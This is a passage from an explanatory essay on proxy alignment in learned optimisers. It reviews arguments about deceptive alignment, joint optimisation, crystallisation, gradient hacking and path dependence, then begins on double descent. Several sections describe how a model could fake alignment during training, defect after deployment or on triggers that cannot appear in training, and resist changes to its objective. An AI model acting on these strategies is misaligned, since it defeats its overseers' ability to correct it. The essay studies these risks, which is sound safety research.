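# Proxy alignment in learned optimisers during training, and the analogy with double descent

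## What is a learned optimiser, and when is it proxy-aligned?

A learned optimiser, or mesa-optimiser, is a machine-learning model that has learned in training to search through possible actions, plans or outputs for those that do well on an internal objective. No programmer specifies that objective, and training checks only how well the model's outputs score, so the objective can be a proxy, something that goes with a high score in training but not always elsewhere. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) coined the term mesa-optimiser in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, and suggested that such a model might first become good at pursuing proxies and only later come to pursue the objective that training rewards. Neural networks show another sort of late improvement in double descent, where error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as a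 model grows or trains for longer. Comparing the two requires first separating the several things people can mean when they say a model is doing well.

### Two searches, two objectives

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start training at roughly random values. The programmers supply either a loss, a number that rises as the model's outputs get worse, or a reward, which rises as they get better. A reward suits reinforcement learning, where the model takes actions in an environment. Gradient descent calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the loss on a batch of training examples, makes those changes, and repeats with the next batch. Since every setting of the parameters is a different model, this is a search through a space of models. Each step moves to a nearby model that seems likely to score slightly better,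 without accounting for models further away.

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an *optimiser* only if it searches internally through a space of possibilities for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. Gradient descent meets this definition, as does a planning program that compares possible moves. A bottle cap does not, because it runs no search, even though people have optimised it for keeping water in a bottle. An ordinary image classifier is much like the cap in this respect. Whether a system is an optimiser depends on the algorithm inside it, so behaviour alone cannot settle the question.

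A network could, however, learn to plan by predicting the outcomes of several courses of action and picking the one it ranks highest. Training would then involve two optimisers, one of which produced the other. The paper calls gradient descent the *base optimiser* and the network the *mesa-optimiser* (*mesa*, from the Greek for below, is used as the opposite of *meta*). The mesa-optimiser is the whole network running a certain kind of algorithm, not a small agent hidden inside it.

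Each optimiser has its own objective. The *base objective* is the criterion by which gradient descent selects between models, usually the expected total reward in reinforcement learning. The *mesa-objective* is the criterion by which the learned optimiser selects between its own possible outputs. If one assumes, generously, that the learned optimiser always finds the best policy by its own measure (a policy being a rule that assigns an action to each situation), the two fit together like this:

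$$\theta^{*} = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_{\theta})\big], \qquad \text{where}\quad \pi_{\theta} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\pi_{\theta}$ for the policy they produce. Gradient descent (left) chooses the parameters whose policy does best on the base objective, while the model (right) chooses the policy that does best on its mesa-objective. The mesa-objective affects the score on the base objective only through the policy, so two models with different mesa-objectives and the same behaviour on the training data get the same score.

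Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the gap with evolution, which selected humans for genetic fitness and produced brains that care about food, community and mating. Those concerns served fitness well enough in the ancestral environment, but people with the same brains now sometimes decide not to have children, which lowers their genetic fitness. Hubinger and colleagues offer the analogy only as an illustration and do not expect it to hold up under close inspection.

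Why gradient descent would produce a search procedure at all is a separate matter, and for this the paper has a toy calculation. Measure optimisation in bits, each bit halving the set of candidate policies still in play. Suppose the environment contains $N$ kinds of situation, each needing its own policy, and the base optimiser has $P$ bits to spend. It can spend $f(x)$ of them on building a model able to do $x$ bits of search for itself whenever it runs. The other $P - f(x)$ bits go into ready-made habits, which have to cover all $N$ situations, so each situation receives

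$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits in total. As $N$ grows the first term shrinks towards nothing while $x$ stays put. Varied tasks therefore favour a model that searches. Noughts and crosses, which a few fixed rules solve perfectly, gives gradient descent no reason to build one.

Learned optimisation was still a theoretical concern in 2019. *Risks from Learned Optimization* gave no general and precise definition of an optimiser, and researchers could see too little of a network's workings to check whether a given model was one. Experimenters have often avoided this difficulty by defining goals through behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) ascribes a goal to a model when its behaviour in some setting amounts to performing a task well, whether or not anything inside the model represents that goal. Its results therefore concern behaviour, and inferring a mesa-objective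 from them requires a further argument.

### How a proxy gets through training

In Hubinger and colleagues' running example, designers train a robot to clean floors. The robot could learn the objective of sweeping a dusty floor as many times as possible. It would score well in training because sweeping leaves the floor clean, but if it gets the chance to scatter the dust it has swept up, it will do so in order to sweep the floor again. Another robot might learn to maximise the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. This also cleans the floor in the training rooms, where the floor is the easiest place to get dust, but in a home with a potted plant the robot may vacuum up the soil instead if that is easier.

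Both robots are *proxy-aligned*, but cause and effect run in opposite directions. For the sweeper, a clean floor is a side effect of pursuing the proxy, which the paper calls side-effect alignment. For the dust collector, cleaning the floor is a means to the proxy, which is instrumental alignment. In general, a model is proxy-aligned when increasing some quantity in the training environment raises both the mesa-objective and the base objective, so that a model that increases it to pursue the mesa-objective also raises the base objective. In a different environment, that link can break while the model keeps its skill.

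Proxy alignment is one form of *pseudo-alignment*, which covers any mesa-objective that agrees with the base objective on past training data but not reliably on other data. Hubinger and colleagues list two more forms. A model is approximately aligned when its objective is the base objective with some error, for instance because the network cannot represent the base objective exactly. It is suboptimality-aligned when it behaves well because of a defect in its reasoning. For example, a robot whose objective is to minimise the total amount of stuff in existence will clean diligently as long as it believes that the dirt it removes ceases to exist. If it learns that the dirt still exists, it can stop behaving well, even in the room where it was trained.

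### Robust alignment and deceptive alignment

A *robustly aligned* model has a mesa-objective that agrees with the base objective in new kinds of situations as well as in training. This can happen through *internal alignment*, where training has built the base objective into the model's own objective. It can also happen through *corrigible alignment*, where the model has learned what the base objective is, as a fact about the world, and its own objective points to that knowledge, so it pursues whatever it understands the base objective to be.

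In *deceptive alignment* the model has the same knowledge but a different objective. It scores well because a low score would lead gradient descent to change it, and it might then stop pursuing its current objective. In the 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger used Buck Shlegeris's analogy of three people who follow the Bible for different reasons but whom an observer could not tell apart by their conduct alone. Jesus follows it because he already wants what God wants, Martin Luther because he wants to find out what it tells him to do and then do it, and Blaise Pascal because he wants to avoid hell.

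Hubinger and colleagues use a three-by-three grid to show when deception helps a model achieve its own objective. The base objective is to reach corner A. The model's objective is to reach corner B in as many as possible of five episodes, and gradient descent can change the model only after the first two. If the model goes to B in either of those, training replaces its objective and it goes to A from then on, so it reaches B once. If it deceptively goes to A both times, it keeps its objective and reaches B in the remaining three. Deception is the better strategy only if the model's objective extends beyond the current episode, and the model has some information about what training selects for and predicts that the threat of modification will end.

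Under the 2019 paper's definition, deceptive alignment is still a kind of proxy alignment, because the model pursues the base objective as a means to something else. Keeping the terms separate is clearer, though, because further training affects the two kinds of model differently. When the training data include a case where the proxy and the base objective disagree, a plainly proxy-aligned model fails it, which gives gradient descent an error to correct, whereas a competent deceptive model passes.

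### Scores and objectives

*Training error* measures a model's mistakes on the examples it was trained on. Double descent is a pattern in *test error*, which measures the model's mistakes on examples that the experimenters held back, normally from the same source. A model that has memorised its training examples can have no training error but high test error.

A low test error does not show which objective a model has learned. In another of Hubinger and colleagues' examples, an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in training is red. Pursuing "reach a door" or "reach something red" earns the same reward in training, and would in any number of new mazes from the same generator, since those doors would be red too. A perfect score on the new mazes is good evidence that the agent can navigate, but no evidence about which of the two objectives it has. Distinguishing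 them requires a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. Such a maze introduces a *distribution shift*, a change in the kind of situation the model meets, whereas a normal test set contains only new examples of the kind seen in training.

An agent that fails after a shift may have lost its capabilities or may be pursuing the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order alongside an expert bot that knew the order. When the experimenters flipped the agent's view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it capably around the obstacles and kept incurring penalties, even though the penalties were among its inputs. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco and colleagues,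 2021) defines *goal misgeneralisation* as keeping one's capabilities in a new situation but pursuing the wrong goal there. Only the agent that followed the wrong bot fits this definition. The agent with the flipped view had lost its capabilities, so its failure doesn't show what its goal was.

When several models fit the training data equally well, which one training produces depends partly on chance, such as the random starting values, and partly on *inductive bias*, the tendency of a training process to arrive at some kinds of model rather than others. Hubinger's talk gives a simple example, which he credits to the researcher Ajeya Cotra. A classifier is trained on blue shapes of one form and red shapes of another, then tested with the colours swapped. Colour and form worked equally well as rules in training, so the training score cannot explain why, by Hubinger's account, the classifier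 always learns colour.

More informative training data do not always remove the ambiguity. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a button that turns on a lamp after ten seconds. The light earns the reward, and pressing the button is the only way to get it. The delay makes it possible to tell that the reward is for the light rather than the press. But a model whose objective is button presses and a model whose objective is lamplight will both press the button as often as they can, so a training process that compares only their behaviour cannot distinguish between them.

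### The base objective and the intended goal

So far the base objective has been the standard of success, but it may differ from what the designers wanted. Hubinger and colleagues call matching the mesa-objective to the base objective the *inner alignment* problem, and matching the base objective to the designers' intended goal the *outer alignment* problem. In Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022), a strawberry-picking robot cuts the fruit into little pieces so that it counts as having picked more. If the base objective is that count, only outer alignment has failed. Both can also fail together. Bengio and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that designers can specify a goal imperfectly and the model can then generalise badly even from that.

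This affects what would count as a good ending to a proxy-aligned phase. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, 2025) describes a coding agent whose reward is the number of test cases it passes plus a score from an automated grader. Some of the test cases are wrong. An agent that aims to write correct code will fail those, so training favours a *reward-seeker*, which will pass them, over the agent the developers had in mind. If the coding agent began with a rough proxy and further training replaced it with the base objective, it would end up caring about passing bad tests, and its designers might well have preferred the proxy.

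### The hypothesis and its rivals

The hypothesis is that a learned optimiser first becomes competent at pursuing proxies for the base objective and then, with more training, becomes robustly aligned with that objective. Hubinger and colleagues write more tentatively that mesa-optimisers "might tend to start their development as proxy aligned before becoming robustly aligned", and they qualify the later step with "possibly". They support this with an informal argument about the order in which gradient descent builds the parts of a model.

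One rival possibility is that the model stays proxy-aligned, which is the natural expectation when training never includes the equivalent of a blue door. Another is that the model becomes deceptively aligned. In the 2022 talk, Hubinger assumes a model that is proxy-aligned at the start of training, considers how it might become internally, corrigibly or deceptively aligned, and argues that deception is the default outcome.

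A model may also learn the intended goal before a proxy. David Wheaton argues in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* that pre-training, the initial stage in which a language model learns to predict text, should give the model an understanding of what its designers want before it has any long-term goals. Later training would then only need to direct the model towards something it already understands, leaving little role for a proxy.

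Or the model may have no single objective. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that a model may have a "kludge" of motivations, each active in its own contexts, and mention an experimental model that cares about exploiting flaws in its reward when writing code but behaves well in chat. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) raise a similar doubt for a different reason. On their account, a language model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant, and beliefs and goals belong to that character. They leave open whether the network also has some agency of its own. If it has none, the network has no mesa-objective, and the question about order becomes one about how the character's aims change during training.

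## Why might a proxy come first, and what could follow it?

The hypothesis of a proxy-aligned phase claims that gradient descent finds proxies before it finds the base objective, and that the base objective replaces them with more training. The first claim has better arguments for it. The second is harder to defend because the training that could correct a model's objective also gives the model the knowledge it would need to hide that objective.

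### Why proxies come cheap

A training set eliminates an objective only if pursuing it worsens performance on at least one example. Usually many objectives survive, and most of them differ from the base objective somewhere outside the training set. *Risks from Learned Optimization* calls this unidentifiability, and infers from it that most learned optimisers that score well will be pseudo-aligned. That would follow if gradient descent picked among the surviving objectives at random, but the classifier that always learns colour is a counterexample, because a random choice between its two equally good rules would produce an even split. The argument is incomplete without a reason why gradient descent would favour proxies.

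One such reason is that, with so many surviving objectives, some will almost certainly take less space to write down than the base objective. The paper again uses evolution as an example. Food and pain are easy to define in terms of sensory input, so a concern for them takes little space to encode in a brain. A concern for spreading one's genes would have needed a built-in account of DNA, because early humans could not have learned about it from anything they saw or touched.

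A proxy also reduces the thinking an agent has to do. A child who cared only about her genetic fitness would have to work out that stubbing a toe now makes her slightly less likely to have children twenty years later. If she simply dislikes pain, she can skip that calculation, because evolution has in effect done it for her, and use the time to make better plans. This is a problem for the second half of the hypothesis, because a model with a decent proxy and more time to plan may outscore a model with the right objective and less time, in which case further training would not favour replacing the proxy.

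The argument that directly concerns order is based on how gradient descent builds a network. It adjusts each parameter given the current values of the others, so a component that helps only in combination with another brings no benefit until the other works. The robot that fills its vacuum cleaner with dust, for example, has to predict how its movements affect the dust. A robot that collected dust in order to clean floors would need the same predictions, plus some grasp of how collecting dust leads to clean floors. That grasp is useless to a robot that can't yet collect dust, so the proxy would come first. The paper's argument applies only if the network's computation divides neatly in this way, which it often might not. A robot whose camera shows whether the floor is clean may be able to learn to pursue clean floors without first learning to pursue dust.

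It is also unclear whether an early proxy is an objective, since a network early in training may have only simple heuristics. Astral Codex Ten describes an insect that mistakes anything with a red dot for a female of its species, and so tries to mate with the Japanese flag. The insect follows a proxy, but it runs no search and has no goal to protect. If all early proxies are like this, a network could lose them without ever having been a proxy-aligned optimiser in the strict sense.

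### The pull towards the base objective weakens

Suppose a model's proxy disagrees with the base objective in some fraction of training cases, and that each disagreement costs one error. Halving the disagreement then removes fewer and fewer errors as the proxy improves:

| Cases in which the two disagree | Errors removed per hundred cases by halving this | Chance that a random batch of 100 contains any such case |
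|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | almost 100% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 10% |

Halving an error rate from 0.1% to 0.05% may be as hard as halving it from 10% to 5%, but the improvement is a hundredth the size. Mark Xu (2020) builds on this point in *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual kind of gradient descent.) Xu imagines training a model to say what a human would say. A model that aims instead to say things humans find reasonable will do nearly as well, since the two seldom differ. The few cases where they do differ put hardly any pressure on the model's objective, while a better understanding of the world may still improve its performance on many other examples.

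That comparison matters more than the diminishing returns themselves. Weak pressure towards the intended objective is still enough if training lasts long enough and nothing else changes. But the model is also learning about its training, and it may learn enough to deceive before training corrects its objective. Returns to that knowledge diminish too, which the table doesn't show.

Trainers can also make the proxy and the intended objective disagree more often in training. In another of Xu's examples, they want a model to pick apples and it has learned to take round red things off trees. They could add red ornaments, light bulbs and tomatoes to the training data. If such cases made up half of every batch, the disagreement would be back at 50%, and halving it would remove 25 errors per hundred. This practice is called adversarial training, and its main limit is that someone has to think of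 the cases. According to *Risks from Learned Optimization*, if gradient descent reaches shorter objectives more easily, trainers must find, for every shorter objective, a case that distinguishes it from the one they want. An objective ten bits long has 1,023 shorter rivals, and one of twenty bits has over a million. A single well-chosen case can eliminate many rivals, so the work need not grow as fast as their number, but it could still be hard to finish for a complicated objective.

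Nor would the ornaments expose a deceptively aligned model, as Xu points out, since it would leave them alone until training was over.

### Joint optimisation and the ways out of it

*Deceptive Alignment*, part of a 2019 paper by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, discusses what happens once a learned optimiser has some idea of what training selects for. The optimiser could learn this through gradient descent, because each small piece of information about the base objective tends to improve its score. It could also learn it from its inputs. For example, an agent that forecasts technology shares might receive data about current AI systems and work out what it is and how companies train similar systems.

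If the model also has an objective that outlasts the current round of training, and expects the threat of modification to pass, it has a reason to cooperate for now. It may do so badly, either by defecting too soon or by trying to serve its own objective and the base objective at once, which Hubinger and colleagues call *joint optimisation*. A model that tries to serve both still makes errors, so gradient descent keeps some pressure on its objective. This arrangement can't last, because continued training will remove those errors one way or another.

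Hubinger and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. Once the robot that wants dust in its vacuum cleaner has a good idea of what its trainers reward, it may become internally aligned and want clean floors, which the paper calls *internalisation*. It may become corrigibly aligned, with its objective turning into a *pointer* to its beliefs about what training rewards. Or it may still want dust but clean perfectly so that training doesn't change its objective, in which case the objective *crystallises*.

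The mechanism behind crystallisation is the chain rule from calculus. Let $\phi$ stand for the parameters that encode the objective, $y$ for the model's output and $L$ for the loss. Gradient descent changes $\phi$ in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \phi} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial \phi}.$$

A completely deceptive robot would clean the floor in the same way whether it ultimately wanted dust, stamps or paperclips. Changing $\phi$ therefore does not change $y$, so the last factor is zero and the loss gives no gradient for changing the objective.

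"Crystallise" is a stronger word than the equation supports. When training exerts no pull on the objective, the objective is still free to change, and Hubinger and colleagues allow for random drift and for any general pressure towards simpler or faster computation. Xu describes one way a model might resist such changes, known as gradient hacking. If the model's objective is the text "eat apples", which is ten characters long, then wherever its calculations use a number $n$, it could use $n$ times the length of the objective divided by ten. This makes no difference while the objective stays the same, but changing it to "eat pears" shrinks every such number by a tenth, and the calculations go wrong. This is a thought experiment, and it would be demanding for a model, which would have to arrange its own parameters through its behaviour in training.

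Hubinger and colleagues give reasons that favour different ways out of proxy alignment. An internalised model runs fastest, since it doesn't have to look up the objective or watch for a chance to defect. But it has to store the whole base objective, whereas a deceptive or corrigible model can read part of it off its surroundings each time. A corrigible model needs an existing model of the base objective to point to, and by the time one exists, the model may already be deceptive. The model may also learn faster than gradient descent can correct it. If its memory carries over from one run to the next, it can build on its own conclusions, while gradient descent makes only a small change after each mistake. After an ill-timed defection, gradient descent might also improve the robot's planning instead of changing its objective, until the robot stops making mistakes that anyone can detect. Hubinger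 and colleagues lean towards deception but call the analysis speculative, which seems right, since they don't quantify any of these effects.

### A deceptive agent in a few lines of code

*Simple experiments with deceptive alignment* (2023) reduces the situation to arithmetic. An agent has to output a number $y$ as close to zero as possible, so the base loss is $y^2$. The agent's own objective is a number $\theta$, and it wants its outputs to be close to $\theta$ over all 100 episodes, an episode being one run of the task. The program allows it only one kind of policy, which is to pick a coefficient $c$ and output $c\theta$. A coefficient of 1 means pursuing its own objective openly. A coefficient of 0 means doing exactly what training rewards, whatever $\theta$ happens to be. After each episode, gradient descent adjusts the objective:

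$$\theta_{\text{next}} = \theta - \eta\cdot 2c^2\theta = \theta\,(1 - 2\eta c^2)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, the size of the step. At $c=0$ the objective stays put, which is crystallisation in its purest form. The program treats the agent in each episode as a separate player who hands $\theta$ on to the next, and finds the best coefficients by working backwards from the last episode.

In the first experiment, $\theta$ began at 0.8, and the learning rate was 1 for twenty episodes of training, then 0 for eighty episodes of deployment. The agent started with a coefficient of 0.03, so it output 0.024 instead of the 0.8 its objective required, and gave up less than 0.2% of its objective in that step.

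The best value of $c$ for the agent is not exactly zero, because raising $c$ slightly above zero brings a benefit proportional to $c$, while the damage to its objective grows with $c^2$. A very small amount of self-interest therefore always does the agent more good than harm. In this case, joint optimisation shrinks but never quite disappears, even though the agent plans perfectly. This counts slightly against the idea that a competent model must end up at one extreme or the other.

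The second experiment kept the learning rate at 1 for all hundred episodes, with no deployment. The agent began with a coefficient of 0.05, sacrificing most of its early score to slow the change in its objective, although the experimenter had expected it to act on that objective at once and quickly lose it. By the end, $\theta$ had still fallen from 0.8 to 0.08, whereas the same agent, with the same preferences, had kept its objective almost intact when training had a known end.

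The programmer supplied the agent's ability to plan, its concern for all hundred episodes and its exact knowledge of the schedule. Gradient descent can change only $\theta$. The program therefore shows that deception can be the best strategy for such an agent, but not whether training would ever produce one. The learning rate of 1 is also peculiar. At that rate, the objective of an agent that always used a coefficient of 1 would jump between 0.8 and −0.8 without settling, so openly pursuing the objective does not lead to alignment here as one would expect. The experimenter planned to add uncertainty about when training ends and to replace the single coefficient with a neural network.

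### A race in four numbers

Whether a deceptive agent appears in the first place depends on what develops when, and Xu has a simple numerical illustration of that. Four quantities describe the model, each running from 0 to 1:

- *Environment model*: at 0 the model doesn't know that its environment exists, and at 1 it knows it perfectly.
- *Alignment*: at 0 the objective is random, and at 1 it is a perfect copy of the base objective.
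- *Pointer*: at 0 there is none, and at 1 the model's objective refers to the base objective with complete reliability.
- *Power*: at 0 the model can do nothing, and at 1 it is capable enough to bring the training loss to zero.

All four rise with training and show diminishing returns. The pointer can start to form only once the environment model passes 0.5, at step 31, because before then the environment model contains too little for a pointer to refer to. Without deception, the pointer is complete at step 530, before internal alignment, and training continues until step 999, when power reaches 1. The result is a corrigibly aligned model.

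Xu then supposes that a model can conceive of deception once its environment model passes 0.6, and succeed at it once its power passes 0.7. Both conditions hold at step 125. From then on, improving the objective or the pointer no longer improves the score, so both level off while knowledge and power continue to 1. The pointer is still incomplete when training ends.

Logarithmic curves reproduce this timetable exactly. If the environment model and power both follow $\log_{1000}(t+1)$ at step $t$, they cross 0.5 at step 31, 0.6 at step 63 and 0.7 at step 125, and reach 1 at step 999. A pointer that follows $\log_{500}(t-30)$ starts at step 31 and finishes at step 530. The model understands enough to think of deception by step 63, but lacks the power to succeed at it until step 125. Power is about 0.908 when the pointer is complete, so if Xu had assumed that successful deception takes a power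 of 0.91 instead of 0.7, the same curves would have ended in corrigible alignment.

So the thresholds determine which happens first, and they did not come from an experiment. Xu acknowledges that the example is a rough picture that leaves out much of what would happen in real training. The example also treats deception as all or nothing. If a model began by deceiving only in part, as the agent with the coefficient of 0.03 did, its objective and pointer would keep improving slowly for a while after step 125.

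### Does it matter which route training takes?

Everything so far assumes that the order of development affects the final model. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger treats that as an open question and considers both answers. *Path dependence* is high when similar training runs can produce very different models, depending on what each happened to learn first, and low when they all produce much the same model. As evidence for high path dependence, he cites researchers who fine-tuned copies of BERT, an early language model, on the same data and found that some copies behaved alike on new tasks while others behaved very differently. For low path dependence, he cites experiments in which gradient descent arrived at particular solutions about as often as random sampling of parameters would, counting only the samples that fit the data. He also cites grokking, where networks converge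 on an exact solution long after they have fitted their training data. In 2022 he leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

Hubinger first considers the case of high path dependence, and assumes training so varied and adversarial that every model that survives it fully understands what its trainers want. The model starts with proxies, and it becomes internally aligned if gradient descent perfects them before the model understands that it is in training. He thinks this is unlikely for any complicated objective. Improving the proxies and improving the model's knowledge both bring diminishing returns, so gradient descent should work on both together and is unlikely to finish one before making much progress on the other.

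More probably, then, the model will at some point know more about the base objective than its proxies express. Hubinger calls this gap an overhang, and closing it improves the model's score. A pointer to the base objective would close the gap, but pointers can be subtly wrong. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees has a simple pointer to its mother, which fails if it sees a human first. Learning later who its mother is doesn't help, because the duckling cares about the first thing it saw. Training would have to find and repair every such flaw, and each repair would leave less to gain from further repairs.

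He argues that deception closes the overhang more easily than corrigibility does. Gradient descent keeps the proxies and extends them in time, so an agent that wanted gold coins in the current episode now wants them in future episodes too. Using its existing ability to plan, it reasons that the way to get the most coins eventually is, for now, to do what training rewards. It immediately applies everything it knows about the base objective, including whatever it has just learned, whereas a corrigible model uses only the knowledge that its pointer picks out.

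If path dependence is low, Hubinger compares finished models, dividing each into a world model, a planning procedure and an objective. The world model and planning procedure have to be about equally good in any model that does well, so he compares the lengths of the objectives. An internally aligned model has to store the whole base objective, and a corrigible one has to store the shortest pointer to that objective that always works. A deceptive model can store any long-term objective, however short. As the base objective becomes more complicated, the aligned and corrigible models have to store more but the deceptive one does not, so a strong enough bias towards simplicity favours deception.

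This second argument does not depend on a proxy-aligned phase. If training produces the same model whatever path it takes, early proxies do not affect that model, and the deceptive model's objective could be one that never correlated with the base objective during training. Someone who believes path dependence is low can accept every argument for why proxies come first and still deny that the phase affects the result.

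Xu argues that by the time a model knows enough to deceive, training has already refined its proxy into something roughly as complicated as the base objective. Whatever its own objective is, the model also has a description of the base objective among its beliefs. An internally aligned model therefore holds that description twice, once as its objective and once among its beliefs. A deceptive model holds it once, along with a long proxy, and a corrigible model holds it once, along with a shorter pointer to it. Simplicity therefore slightly favours the corrigible model. A deceptive model with a trivially short objective would be the simplest of all, as in Hubinger's argument, but Xu sees no way for gradient descent to reach it step by step.

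A preference for fast computation counts against deception, because a deceptive model has to derive its good behaviour from an unrelated goal every time it acts. Hubinger agrees but doubts this will help much, arguing that a strong preference for fast computation makes models generalise badly. Xu thinks the extra computation could be tiny. For example, a model could check for a chance to defect once every hundred episodes, or wait for a sign that could never appear in training, such as the prime factors of a very large number that nobody has yet factored.

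Hubinger concludes that deception is the more likely result on either view, but adds that real models almost certainly don't divide cleanly into his three kinds. He also says he doesn't know how large the bias is. Developers could offset a bias of ten bits with about as much selection as it takes to pick the best of a thousand candidates, but with ten thousand bits they might have to rebuild the whole training process.

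### Long-term goals and knowledge of training

Hubinger's shortcut, in which gradient descent extends a proxy's time horizon, assumes that the model develops *situational awareness* before it has long-term goals. A model with situational awareness knows that it is in training and that its current behaviour affects its later parameters. Long-term goals could also come first, which would pose different dangers.

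A model that acquires a long-term goal before it becomes aware of its situation will pursue that goal openly, because nothing it has learned gives it a reason to hide it. Whenever the goal conflicts with the base objective, the model scores worse, and training can reshape or remove the goal. This continues until the model becomes aware of its situation, when it may start to protect whatever goal it then has. In this order of events there is a proxy-aligned phase, and its length matters a great deal because it is the period in which training can correct the goal.

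If awareness comes first, the model has learned what training rewards, but its objective covers only the current episode, so it gains nothing by protecting that objective. Deception then requires training to extend the objective beyond the episode. Wheaton doubts that gradient descent would do this, because it follows the local slope, and a slightly longer horizon may not improve the score at all.

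The three-by-three grid, where a model that goes to its own corner during training gets there only once, makes the difficulty concrete. Let $H$ be the number of coming episodes that the model cares about and $T$ the number of training episodes left. Deception gets the model to its own corner $H - T$ times, so it pays only if

$$H - T > 1.$$

In the original example $H$ was 5 and $T$ was 2. If a thousand training episodes remain, a model that cares about the next 100 episodes behaves identically to one that cares about the next 101, so the slope between them is flat. The benefit appears only when $H$ reaches 1,002. Wheaton adds that before this point a longer view may do harm, since it distracts the model from its current score. Awareness likewise does nothing for deception unless the model already has long-term goals, and the reverse is also true.

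The argument works well against goals that lengthen gradually, but it is weaker if goals have no time limit from the start, as Xu thinks may happen. "Care about apples" is a simpler objective than "care about apples in this episode and ignore all others", so a model that discovers there are apples in later episodes might care about those too, even with no reward for doing so. Hubinger and colleagues regard a third source of long-term goals as the most plausible: tasks that directly reward planning across episodes. Developers who want an agent to manage a long project will have to train some kind of long-term aim into it, and will do so deliberately.

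### Why wouldn't training change the objective instead?

A model in the joint optimisation stage already represents the base objective fairly well, but it performs worse than it could because its search optimises for something else. Gradient descent can act on the resulting errors, and the natural correction would seem to be to make the search optimise for the base objective as the model represents it. If that happens quickly, the model never becomes deceptive.

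Hubinger replies that there are too many slightly different targets. "What training rewards" could mean the number stored in a computer, the words of whoever gives the instructions, or the wishes of the head of the company. These almost always coincide, but a model aimed at the wrong one will fail in some unusual case. A deceptive model avoids this problem because it pursues whichever one it currently believes training rewards. Hubinger also expects that once a model has the machinery for deception, correcting it will mostly make it more careful. If trainers catch it defecting in a staged test and train against that, learning to wait for better evidence that the test is over is a smaller change than acquiring a new objective.

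Both replies describe a model that is already partway to deception. Earlier in training, retargeting looks easier than Hubinger's conclusion suggests, partly because of his own description of it. Asked whether a pointer could replace proxies gradually, he said that a new circuit (a group of connected parameters that performs one function) could slowly take over the model's actions, improving the score as it did so, while the old proxies faded. Gradient descent follows smooth slopes like this, whereas the route to deception through longer goals has the flat stretch just described. But the pointer's advantage also shrinks as the pointer gets more accurate. Which slope is steeper, and at what stage of training, depends on real networks and can't be settled by theory.

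Wheaton argues that language models are likely to understand the base goal before they are capable of deception. The danger is that a model settles on a long-lasting proxy before it understands the base goal. Wheaton thinks pre-training makes the opposite order likely, because it scores each predicted word separately and so gives the model no reason to acquire long-term goals. By the time developers begin fine-tuning, the later training in which they shape the model's behaviour, the model would already understand the base goal, and learning a separate proxy would be extra work.

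Even if a model understands the base goal imperfectly, whether it could be deceptive depends on whether its goal and its understanding of the base goal are one concept or two. Suppose developers want a model to follow instructions unless doing so would breach ethical norms, and the model has some of the norms wrong. If its goal is its own best idea of what they want, it has no second goal to conceal and can't tell that its idea differs from what they want. Its mistakes show up as errors, and correcting them improves both the idea and the goal. A model with the same flawed idea of the norms, but whose goal is to make paperclips, can deceive straight away. It can act on its flawed idea while it waits for a chance to pursue its own goal, and everything it learns about the norms makes the deception better.

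Wheaton also argues that the usual account of deception contains a reason to doubt it. A deceptive model behaves well in training because pursuing its real goal would lower its score, so the training data must contain cases where that goal and the base goal disagree. The same cases were presumably there earlier, when the model had the proxy but could not yet deceive, and training on them should have corrected the proxy. Deception therefore requires the proxy to survive that earlier period. It might do so if these cases are rare, as in the bottom row of the table above, or if they come late in training. Wheaton expects developers to begin with short tasks and move on to long ones, which would leave plenty of time for correction in between.

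The essay's figure of less than 1% is based on this ordering, not on any experiment or calculation. The argument applies best to tasks that a model can read a lot about beforehand, and Wheaton concedes that robots may be different. It also depends on how good the early understanding has to be. A vague notion of helpfulness is harmless if it becomes more exact as the model learns, but if it becomes a fixed goal while still vague, it is another proxy, and the older arguments for deception apply to it unchanged.

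Retargeting could also produce a reward-seeker. Human raters make some predictable mistakes, such as rewarding a flattering falsehood over an unwelcome truth. A model that learned this in pre-training could score higher by aiming for good ratings than by following instructions ethically. Wheaton calls such models direct reward optimisers and leaves them out of the estimate.

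## What is double descent in model size and data?

The case for a proxy-aligned phase rests on thought experiments and toy programs. Double descent has been measured, but in test error, so its relevance to objectives depends on why that error rises and falls. Double descent is easier to understand in model size and data than in training time, because a calculation with two unknowns is enough to show the whole effect.

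### The classical expectation

Statisticians long expected test error to fall and then rise in a U shape as a model gains parameters. A straight line fitted to wavy data misses the waves however much data there is, an error called *bias*. A very flexible curve can pass through every point, including measurement errors, so it would look quite different if someone collected the data again. This sensitivity to the data is called *variance*. On this view, small models have high bias and large ones have high variance, so a medium-sized model has the lowest test error. A standard textbook warns that a model with no training error "will typically generalize poorly".

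Practitioners, however, routinely trained neural networks large enough to fit every training example, and those networks did well on new data. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, proposed that the textbook account and the practitioners' results described two parts of one longer curve.

### Either side of the interpolation threshold

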